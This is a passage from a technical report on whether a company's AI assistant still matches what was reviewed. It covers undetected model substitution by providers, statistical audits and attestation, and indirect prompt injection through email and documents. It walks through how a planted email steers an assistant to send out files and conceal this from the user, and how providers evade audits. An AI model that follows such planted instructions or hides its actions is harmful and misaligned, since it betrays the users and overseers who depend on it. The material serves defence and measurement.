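A company can limit this drawback by keeping the lock file but replacing it regularly. Lagermann says he checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and updates an affected one the next morning. A company can delay routine updates by a few days to give others time to discover a hijacked release, but it can't delay urgent security fixes. Either way, it has new code to review. In Corelight's server, 23 packages changed in five weeks, and few companies will read that many for a single tool.

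## Whether the model in service is the model that was reviewed

The provider controls the model behind the endpoint, so a company's office assistant can change overnight even if the company has frozen every file of its document-search package. This model substitution can happen with or without an announcement, and without any change to the host's settings.

### How the model behind an endpoint changes

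In an announced replacement, the provider sets a date after which an older model is no longer available, and the company has to move to another. This can also interrupt research. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 19 models follow instructions that an attacker planted in files and other content. Anthropic retired one of the 19, Claude 3 Haiku, before the researchers had measured how well it worked without attacks, so the results lack that baseline. A company likewise cannot repeat its tests on a reviewed model after it is retired, so it is harder to tell whether a new fault comes from the model or from a tool.

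A model name that points to the newest version can stay the same while the model changes. For example, a provider might offer "model-5-2026-03-01", which identifies one release, and "model-5", which the provider can move to the next release at any time. Even if the provider documents this, a review that records only "model-5" does not identify the model it covered.

Automatic routing sends a request to another model or another provider, for example when the first is busy. Gateways, which sell access to many developers' models through one endpoint, often do this. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenRouter discloses where it sends requests. A reviewer who has a list of the possible destinations can test every model that might answer. A fallback model that handles 1% of requests needs the same tests as the main one, since an attacker's message may be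 in that 1%.

Providers also serve compressed versions, storing the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and money. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, lists 37 endpoints on OpenRouter that sold one of two models with public weights, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Four endpoints advertised 16-bit weights, 15 advertised 8-bit, eight advertised 4-bit, and ten stated no precision. A customer who chose only by the model's name could have received any of these.

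Undisclosed substitution occurs when a customer pays for one model and receives another. Zhang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to closed models, often in countries where the developer does not sell it. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a model identity check, and three more gave replies that differed substantially from the official model's. On a medical exam benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly through Google's endpoint and about 37% through each of the three services.

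Commercial gateways have the problem too. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports silent model substitutions among the ten it measured. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) points out that the cause may be a configuration error, cost-cutting or deliberate misrepresentation. It also distinguishes replacing every reply from replacing a fraction of them, which it calls dilution. Dilution is harder to catch because most replies are genuine.

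### The same tools with a different model

Some of the review's findings still hold after any of these changes. The mail gateway discards messages to outside addresses whichever model writes them. But if the assistant's safety depends on the model ignoring instructions in a hostile email, a new model can make the assistant unsafe.

Experiments that vary only the model, keeping the tools and the host fixed, measure how much the choice of model matters. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in the same simulated settings. Each scenario paused a conversation just before the model read outside content, and the participant could write part of that content. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and concealed it from the user. Of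 about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Suppose an attacker sends the office assistant 20 messages, each succeeding independently at the model's average rate. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 10% with the first model and 1 − 0.915^20 ≈ 83% with the second. A stranger writing to the company's mailbox would probably succeed less often against both models than the participants did, because the participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for.

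General ability did not predict these rates well. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation (r = −0.31, p = 0.3) between attack success and scores on a test of graduate-level science. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. The model's family and training recipe seemed to matter more.

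Newer models were not always safer. Nguyen and colleagues ran all 19 models in the same host program, which let the model issue one command per turn on an isolated computer. To measure attack success, they had a language model read the record of each run and used automatic checks to look for traces such as stolen files or altered credentials. The table compares older and newer models from the same developer.

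| Older model | Newer model | Success by the judge (older, newer) | Success by automatic checks (older, newer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | 16.8%, 33.8% | 7.5%, 27.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.5%, 8.4% | 9.8%, 8.6% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | 26.3%, 12.6% | 25.8%, 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 17.6%, 41.9% | 15.3%, 36.2% |

Both measures got worse in the first and last rows and better in the other two, although Claude's improvement nearly disappears under the automatic checks. The comparisons are not perfectly matched because the number of runs ranged from 519 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1,832 for GPT-4o mini, but the Gemini gap is too large for that difference alone to explain.

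Without attacks, the newer Gemini model completed 92.5% of the tasks, compared with 67.5% for the older one. A company that tested only ordinary requests before switching would have seen this improvement but missed that attacks now succeeded more than twice as often.

Another pair of Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had succeeded during the competition, and 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Part of this gap probably comes from how they chose the attacks, because participants had aimed some of them at Gemini 2.5 Pro and none at Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition.

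A low attack success rate can also result from the test's limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in *INFUSE*, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading it as robustness, because a spending limit cut the model's runs short. Their judge, GPT-4o mini, also tended to miss attacks that people judged successful.

The effect of a model change depends on where the hostile text appears. In *LivePI* (2026), hostile instructions in emails succeeded between 2.0% and 20.0% of the time, depending on the model, while those in a group chat succeeded against every model tested. Changing the model could therefore matter a lot for an assistant that reads email but not at all for one that reads group chats, at least in the host tested. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) also reports large differences between models in an earlier competition.

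Rankings may not carry over to another host. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their own host program and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Of these, 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some of the failures may be unrelated to the host, since many attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition also failed when repeated on the same model. A company that wants to know how a new model affects its office assistant has to test that model in its own host, with its own tools.

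### Substitution as a statistical question

The company can't retest a new model until it notices that the model has changed. A language model can give different replies to the same question, so a changed reply is weak evidence of a new model. Auditors therefore collect many replies and test the null hypothesis that the endpoint serves the claimed model. The test raises an alarm if the replies would be sufficiently unlikely under that hypothesis.

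Two error rates describe the test. The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when the endpoint is honest. Power is the probability of an alarm when the model really is different, and it depends on the substitute, the number of requests and the substituted share. If the provider uses the substitute for a share ρ of requests, the endpoint's replies follow a mixture:

P(endpoint) = (1 − ρ) · P(claimed model) + ρ · P(substitute)

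If the substitute model answers 10% of requests (ρ = 0.10), about 20 of 200 replies come from it. The sample almost certainly contains evidence of the substitute, but that evidence is mixed in with about 180 genuine replies.

A test that compares averages is poor at detecting an endpoint that sends only a fraction ρ of its requests to a substitute model. If the substitute's replies score δ higher on some measure, on average, than the claimed model's, the endpoint's average rises by only ρδ. Random variation in that average shrinks with the square root of the number of requests, so the auditor needs a number of requests proportional to 1/ρ² to keep the same power. Detecting a 10% substitution therefore takes roughly 100 times as many requests as detecting a complete one.

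False alarms also accumulate over repeated audits. If a company audits an endpoint every week with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the endpoint always serves the reviewed model, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 93%, assuming the audits are independent. The company can repeat the test with fresh requests before accusing anyone.

### From comparing samples to ranking replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set up the problem in this form. Their auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the two sets of replies with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. If k(a, b) measures how similar two texts are, x and x′ are replies from the endpoint, and y and y′ are replies from the trusted copy, the squared discrepancy is

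E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E means the average. The result is zero if replies from different sources resemble each other as much as replies from the same source. With about ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of changes. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 served something different from the weights Meta had released. The test cannot tell whether such a provider had compressed the model, retrained it or replaced it.

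Dishonest providers can adapt. Zhu, Ye and colleagues cite work by Cai and colleagues from 2025, which showed that a provider can evade audits by using a compressed version, by substituting at random, or by recognising benchmark questions and answering those with the real model. In response, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that needs only one reply per prompt and can use ordinary user requests:

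1. The auditor sends a prompt to the endpoint once and to a local copy of the claimed model 100 times.
2. The local copy scores all 101 replies by how far down its own list of likely next words each chosen word was.
3. The auditor records where the endpoint's reply falls among the 100 local ones. A reply that scores higher than 70 of them gets a rank of 0.70.
4. After 100 prompts, the auditor checks whether the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should if both models are the same.

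Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power, or its probability of detecting a substitution, over substitution rates from 0 to 100%. For 4-bit versions of three small models, the average ranged from 0.39 to 0.64. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral it was 0.049, about the same as the 5% false-alarm rate they allowed, so the test could not detect those versions. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 when the provider secretly added instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules.

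When Zhu and colleagues tested real endpoints, the older discrepancy test flagged Hugging Face's endpoint for Mistral in every trial, because the endpoint left out a space at the start of each reply. After they restored the space, the alarm rate fell to 21%. Honest providers differ in many other harmless ways. They choose different temperatures, which control how often the model picks less likely words, and some penalise repeated words or add their own instructions. A test that compares the endpoint with one exact reference configuration can wrongly flag any of these differences as a change of model.

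### How API-TAIL works

Mei and colleagues designed *API-TAIL* to tolerate these differences. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the replies together, whereas a partial substitution adds some replies that remain odd whatever the settings. The test removes the common shift and counts the replies that are still odd. Like the rank-based test, it needs a local copy of the claimed model.

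1. **Score each reply.** The local copy reads the reply word by word (strictly, token by token, where a token is a word or part of one). At each position it calculates the token's surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability it gave that token. It subtracts the surprisal it expected on average, adds up the differences over the whole reply, and divides by their standard deviation. The result is a score z.
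2. **Fit one temperature.** The auditor recalculates the scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01, and keeps the one at which the z scores of all 200 replies add up to nearly zero.
3. **Count the outliers.** At that temperature, the auditor counts the replies with z above 3.
4. **Compare with a threshold.** Beforehand, the auditor has run the same procedure on local replies under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each one, the auditor notes the count that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time, and takes the largest of these counts as the threshold.

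Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three possible tokens at every position. Their surprisals are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30, so the expected surprisal is 0.80 and its variance is 0.49. In a reply of 30 tokens, the expected counts are 21, 6 and 3. If the tokens appear 15, 5 and 10 times instead, the total surprisal is 36.4 rather than the expected 24.1. The standard deviation for 30 tokens is √(30 × 0.49) ≈ 3.85, so z = 12.4 / 3.85 ≈ 3.2, and the reply counts as an outlier.

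One outlier means little, so the audit raised an alarm for short Qwen replies only if more than 7 of the 200 replies were outliers.

How often the test flags an endpoint depends heavily on which configurations count as legitimate. The test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits of short replies when those configurations left out the settings that penalise repetition, and in 3.5% when they included them. An audit of 200 requests incurred less than $0.16 in charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

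### What API-TAIL detects and misses

Mei and colleagues tested short replies of at most 30 tokens and longer ones of up to 400 tokens with the provider's default settings. For Qwen, the main substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by an outside provider. For Gemma, it was a sibling model that uses only part of its network for each token. The table shows the test's power and also includes the previous Qwen release as served by the model's own developer.

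| Claimed model and replies | Substitute | 5% replaced, 200 requests | 10% replaced, 200 requests | 25% replaced, 200 requests | 10% replaced, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | Previous release, outside provider | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, short | Previous release, developer | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Qwen, long | Previous release, outside provider | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
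| Qwen, long | Previous release, developer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Gemma, short | Sibling model | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma, long | Sibling model | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The test is good at detecting a model from another family, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which it nearly always detected at a 10% share. The previous release is the hardest to detect, and a provider could plausibly substitute it because it may already be running. More requests did not help in the fourth row, where power was only 0.07 even with 400 requests and a quarter of the replies replaced.

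What a pass is worth depends on these numbers. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its provider replaces a tenth of its Qwen replies with the previous release, and otherwise believes the provider is honest. If the endpoint passes an audit of 200 short replies with a power of 0.33 and a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, the probability of substitution falls to

(0.10 × 0.67) / (0.10 × 0.67 + 0.90 × 0.965) ≈ 7%.

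It falls to about 3% with the long replies in the third row. It stays at 10% in the fourth row because an endpoint that substitutes another model passes as easily as one that serves the reviewed model.

A pass is also weak evidence that the model has not been compressed. Mei and colleagues counted 8-bit and 4-bit weights as legitimate configurations, and the three 4-bit Qwen endpoints almost never triggered an alarm. A company that reviewed the 16-bit model and considers the 4-bit one a different product would have to remove those configurations from the legitimate set and measure the test's power again. An alarm can also have an innocent cause. When an endpoint openly added its own instructions, the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

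On the 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues considered ordinary and honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They judged honesty from the providers' own information and a short test of the temperature setting. If one of the 26 was secretly substituting a few replies, failing to flag it would be a miss, not a correct pass. Mei and colleagues also created the substitutions themselves, by mixing replies from the substitute's endpoint with replies they had generated locally from the claimed model, rather than catching a provider doing this in service.

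Mei and colleagues found that the two older tests had no power against a 10% substitution, but they had adapted both tests and recalibrated them to allow for the same legitimate configurations. They set the thresholds before scoring any of the collected replies. Still, the company that developed the method also ran the comparison, so an independent team should repeat it before anyone relies on these numbers.

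### Closed models

*API-TAIL* and the rank-based test both need the claimed model's weights, because only the weights give the probability of every token in an arbitrary reply. A company whose assistant runs on a Claude or GPT model doesn't have them. Having only some of the probabilities would not be enough either. When Mei and colleagues used only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, statistical power for long Qwen replies dropped from 0.69 to 0.08.

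An auditor can still compare a gateway with the developer's official endpoint. Lin and colleagues ask questions about mathematics, science, recent events and geography, and require the reasoning and the answer in a fixed format. They then train a classifier to recognise each model from features of its responses, such as correctness, number of steps and length. They avoid asking the model its name, because a gateway can instruct the model how to answer.

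These fingerprints are evidence of a model's identity but don't prove it, as Zhang and colleagues say of their own results. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites an experiment in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. A gateway that recognises the test questions could also send only those to the real model. A match also covers only the period of the test, and the gateway may switch models afterwards.

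For an assistant with tools, the model's choice of tool is a more relevant fingerprint. *AgentProv* (2026) sends each test request repeatedly to two endpoints and compares how often the model picks each option. A company could use the same idea to compare an endpoint with its own earlier records. Suppose that during the review the model answered one request by searching documents in 80 of 100 runs and by reading mail in 20. A month later the counts are 65 and 35. The difference of 0.15 is about 2.4 times its standard error of 0.062, and a difference that large would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

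The company can learn from such a result that something changed, but not whether the provider replaced the model, compressed it or edited its instructions. Even if the test detects no change, the model may respond differently to a hostile email, because the test contained none. Comparing the service with the official endpoint can expose a dishonest gateway, but not a change the developer makes to the model, because that changes the official endpoint too.

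### Pinned versions

The simplest precaution is pinning, which means writing the exact model version, such as "model-5-2026-03-01", into the host's settings and turning off routing to other models. Pinning prevents the accidental changes that happen when the settings use a name that always points to the newest version, and it makes clear which model the review covers.

Pinning a model specifies only which model the company asks for. The provider and any gateway the company uses still have to honour the request. The provider's promises for that model name determine whether it may compress the pinned model, change its default settings or add instructions. Replies may carry a label that identifies the model or the system that served it, and Lin and colleagues use changes in one such label as a sign of switching. But whoever sends the reply also writes the label, so a dishonest gateway can copy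 the expected one.

A pinned version also lasts only until the provider retires it. The company should therefore test the successor while the old version is still available, so that it can compare their results on the same messages.

A company can be more certain that the model in service is the one it reviewed if it runs an open-weight model itself. It downloads the weights, records their content hash at the review and checks the hash whenever the model starts. It then has to trust its own administrators and the software that runs the model, but not an outside provider. It also has to provide and maintain the hardware. This option is not available for closed models.

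### Hardware attestation

Attestation lets a provider's computer give evidence of what software it is running. Zhang and colleagues note that Cai and colleagues evaluated this approach as a way to verify the model behind an endpoint. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor's memory that the rest of the machine, including its operator, is not supposed to be able to read or alter. For the office assistant's model it could work like this:

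1. The provider loads the software that serves the model into the protected environment, and the hardware computes a hash of it.
2. That software computes a hash of the model's weights and adds it to the record.
3. The company's host sends a fresh random number. The processor returns a report containing both hashes, the number and an encryption key created inside the environment, and signs it with a key from the manufacturer.
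4. The host checks the signature and compares the hashes with those from the review.
5. The host encrypts its requests with the key in the report, so that only this environment can read them.

The random number prevents the provider from replaying an old report. The encryption key prevents the provider from showing a genuine report from one machine and sending the requests to another. Large models run on graphics processors, so those processors need the same protection.

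If every check succeeds, the company knows that its requests reach genuine hardware running software and weights with the reviewed hashes. The checks would settle cases the statistical tests cannot, such as an 8-bit version or a previous release that serves one reply in ten. They would not make the model better at resisting a hostile email.

The company still has to trust the chip's manufacturer to protect its signing keys and to have designed the environment without exploitable flaws. It also has to trust whoever examined the serving software, because attestation only confirms which program is running. A program with the right hash could still forward difficult requests to a different model elsewhere, and someone has to read the code to rule that out.

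With a closed model, outsiders may never see the weights or the serving software. The company could still record the attested hashes during its review and refuse to send requests if they change. It would then know that the system is the one it tested, but not what the system contains. This works only if the provider offers attestation, and a provider that secretly substitutes models has little reason to offer it.

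## How reviewed systems respond to wrong or hostile retrieved content

A company may not know how its office assistant will behave next month, even if it freezes every tool and proves that the endpoint serves the reviewed model. Most of the mail and documents the assistant will work on do not exist on the day of the review, and customers, suppliers and strangers will write much of this material.

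Retrieved content also reaches the model in the same form as its instructions. The host combines its standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the employee's request and the text of each message into one sequence of tokens. Markers in the sequence indicate where each part came from, and developers train models to prioritize instructions from the host and the user over text that a tool returns. Training makes the model likely to respect this order, but no code enforces it. Conventional software can avoid this problem by, for example, sending a database the command and a customer's name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. A language model has only one input, and anything in it can affect the output.

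### Faulty documents without an attacker

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to quote a customer a price, and the shared folder contains both last year's price list and this year's. If the document-search tool returns only the old list, the customer gets an outdated price, even though the tool found a matching document and the model copied the figure correctly. If the current list contains a typing error, the assistant repeats it. If the tool returns both lists and neither has a date, the model has no sound way to choose between them. If the tool returns neither, the model may report that it found nothing or invent a plausible figure. A reviewer cannot find these faults in the search package's code, because they are in the folder's contents.

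Models also make mistakes when the search goes reasonably well. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common setup in which a search program finds documents and the model uses them to answer. They gave eleven models 445 harmless questions, each with five Wikipedia paragraphs. The most accurate model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 77.8% correctly and refused 3.8%, so about 18% of its replies were wrong.

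Irrelevant documents make models' answers less accurate. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five small open models on 1,000 harmless questions. The models answered 82% to 92% correctly when they received the evidence, but 20% to 33% when the evidence was mixed with distracting documents. Distraction doesn't explain the whole drop, because the mixed sets also limited how much of the evidence they included.

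OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of how models respond when they cannot retrieve documents. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally need a search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the final message omitted this fact. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted it ten times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The ratio does not show how often either model did so.

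OpenAI also placed the models in simulated email, messaging and sales software. Ambiguous instructions, similar resources and complex permissions made mistakes likely, although every task had a safe solution. The rate of harmful outcomes, such as disclosing data or making an unauthorised payment, was 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. When the models received written rules about when to ask for approval, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. The rules did not reduce Astra's rate of data disclosure, which was 4.3% without them and 4.5% with them. OpenAI made the tasks difficult on purpose, so these rates are not estimates of how often such mistakes happen in ordinary office work.

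### Harmful questions and harmless documents

Retrieved documents can also weaken a model's refusals, so a model that refuses to help with fraud or malware when a reviewer tests it on its own may not refuse in the finished system. An and colleagues tested this with 5,592 harmful questions. The models answered each question once without documents and once with five paragraphs that a search program had picked from English Wikipedia. An automated classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each reply was unsafe.

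Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently when given documents, mostly for the worse. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and these replies spread from 7 categories of harm to all 16. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed. Gemma-7B looked safe with or without documents, but it also refused 22% of the harmless questions.

To test whether Wikipedia supplied the harmful answers, An and colleagues had two models judge the documents. These models found harmful material in only 5.3% of the sets of five paragraphs. With the remaining sets, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe replies 7.9% of the time. In some cases it used harmless information for a harmful purpose, for instance by turning an article about police tracking of vehicles into advice on avoiding pursuit. In others it added knowledge from its training, despite instructions to use only the documents. Even one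 document could change a model's behaviour, and more documents tended to make it less safe.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser studied the same question with more control over the documents. They wrote harmful questions that could be answered from Wikipedia and chose the accompanying articles themselves, so the quality of a search program could not affect the result. The table shows the percentage of 346 harmful questions that each model answered correctly.

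| Model | No documents | Answer in the documents | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

All five models did worst when a document contained the answer. Qwen was the only model for which documents on the same topic without the answer clearly increased the share of replies that safety classifiers judged harmful. This supports An and colleagues' finding for one of the five models. The two studies used different models, which may explain part of the difference. The judges in the earlier study may also have missed usable answers in some articles, since all the answers in the later study came from ordinary Wikipedia pages.

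Many of the refusals in the last column only stated that the documents lacked the information, so a company that tested its assistant with irrelevant documents would get too favourable a result. Both studies relied on automated judges, and in the later one the three safety classifiers agreed only moderately. Neither study tested a current commercial model, so the size of the effect in a new office assistant is unknown. The company can measure it by asking the assistant the same harmful questions with and without the company's documents.

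### How a hostile message takes effect

In these two studies the user asked for something harmful. With indirect prompt injection, the employee's request is innocent and the harmful instruction comes from someone else. One message could pass through the office assistant as follows:

1. Three weeks after the review, a stranger emails an employee what looks like a supplier's newsletter. Part of the text is an instruction meant for the assistant.
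2. The employee asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail.
3. The model requests the mail-reading tool, and the mail server returns the newsletter with the other messages, exactly as its description promises.
4. The host adds all the messages to the model's input, where the stranger's instruction is now in the same sequence as the employee's request.
5. If the model follows the instruction, it requests a document search and then a message to an outside address.
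6. The host checks that both tools are active and that the arguments have the right format. It carries out the requests, or asks the employee for approval if its settings require that.
7. The model writes the summary and leaves out what it has done.

Every tool in this sequence works as reviewed. The harm comes from the model's output in step 5, and nobody could have tested the model with this message before the stranger wrote it. Designs such as CaMeL intervene at step 4 by keeping the stranger's message away from the model that plans the actions. The mail gateway would block the outgoing message after step 6.

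A gateway does not help if the harm stays inside the company. In one scenario from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, a user asked for urgent mail, and a hostile marketing email made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. No data left the mailbox, but the user would have missed the deadline. The agent's log recorded its tool calls, but few people read such logs when the summary looks normal.

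Greshake and colleagues gave an early description of these attacks in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In one demonstration, they hid an instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article, and it led a GPT-4 search application to a second instruction elsewhere. In another, they encoded the hidden text, and the model decoded and followed it. A filter for suspicious words would have found none in the encoded text. The attack has since worked on commercial products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot in the 2025 EchoLeak attack, which began with an email.

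### Injection rates for current models

An injection rate means little unless the reader knows the number of attempts, who ran the test and which safeguards (checks outside the model, such as classifiers that look for attacks) were active. Many of the newest figures depend on attacks collected by Gray Swan, the company that ran Dziemian and colleagues' competition and develops tools for testing AI systems by attacking them. In the table, the success rate is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works.

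| Model | Test and who reported it | Safeguards | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic | Not specified | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic | Not specified | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic | Not specified | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, OpenAI | Not specified | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, OpenAI | On | 8.5% |
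| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's own tracker | Not specified | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's own tracker | Not specified | 94.3% |

Schneier (2026) quotes the first three results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. OpenAI published the next two in September 2026, and the last two come from UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Gray Swan pays for the tracker itself and controls its conclusions, so these two results are the most independent in the table.

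GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one test and 27.0% in the other, probably because the attacks differed, although the safeguards may have differed too. A company therefore should not compare rates from different tests. The table does not show that Gemini 4 Argon is about four times as safe as GPT-6 Astra.

Attack success rates also vary with the kind of work. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts without safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

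A later coding test gave a very different result. Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool, which changes its attacks in response to the model, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards, VentureBeat reports. The newer model was not necessarily worse at coding securely, because the attacks may have become stronger. None of the tests matches the office assistant exactly, so the company cannot simply pick the lowest rate.

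In some tests, safeguards matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of a set of browser environments. For Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 13.8% and 1.9%. Sonnet 4.5 with safeguards was much harder to attack than Opus 4.5 without them. These safeguards belong to Anthropic's own browser product, so a company that builds its own host has to check which ones it will get.

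Claude Opus 5 has the best browser result. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. With several attempts per scenario, the upper limit for a single attempt could be lower. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

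### Repeated attempts against the same system

Attackers can try more than once. The next table compares measured results with the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the success rate of one attempt and n is the number of attempts.

| System | Success at one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
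| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula's result is higher than the test result in every row. Rounding could explain part of the gap for Opus 5, but not the gap for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts.

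This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attempt works 10% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is 5%, so the formula predicts a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. But the attacker would almost always succeed in the first half of the scenarios and never in the second, so the measured rate would be about 50%.

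An average failure rate such as GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% doesn't show how failures are spread across scenarios. The model might fail 8.5% of the time in every scenario, or nearly always in a few and almost never in the rest. In the second case, a company whose assistant does work in which the model nearly always fails gets no benefit from the low average.

In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to attack, yet roughly 12,000 attempts produced at least one success in 13 of the 37 scenarios. For all models, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants did not run out of working attacks.

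### Exposure over many items

The same formula can estimate the risk from the mail that an assistant reads over months. If each hostile item has a 0.1% chance of success, and 1,000 such items arrive independently, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%.

The expected number of successes is one, but the actual number may be zero or several. Other combinations give the following chances of at least one success.

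| Success per hostile item | 10 hostile items | 100 hostile items | 1,000 hostile items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Only hostile items add to the risk of a successful attack. If the assistant reads 2,000 messages a day and one in 1,000 is hostile, it reads two hostile messages a day and 1,000 in 500 days. A company can lower the risk by filtering mail from strangers, which reduces the number of hostile items, or by improving the model and its safeguards, which reduces the share of attacks that succeed. To keep the chance of any success below 5% over 1,000 hostile items, the company would need to hold the attack success rate to about 0.005% per item.

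To show with 95% confidence that the rate of successful attacks is below 0.1%, a company would have to test about 3,000 independent hostile items without any succeeding. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

Like malicious tools, real hostile messages tend to come in batches. One attacker may send the same text to every employee, and the copies may all fail, or many may succeed on the same morning. An attacker who finds a text that works will keep sending it, which raises the success rate far above the test average. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models.

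### Why a fixed set of attacks can overstate a defence

A fixed test set can overstate how well a defence works. Its attacks stay the same while developers improve their models, but a real attacker can see what fails and change the attack until something works. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models pass nearly all of them.

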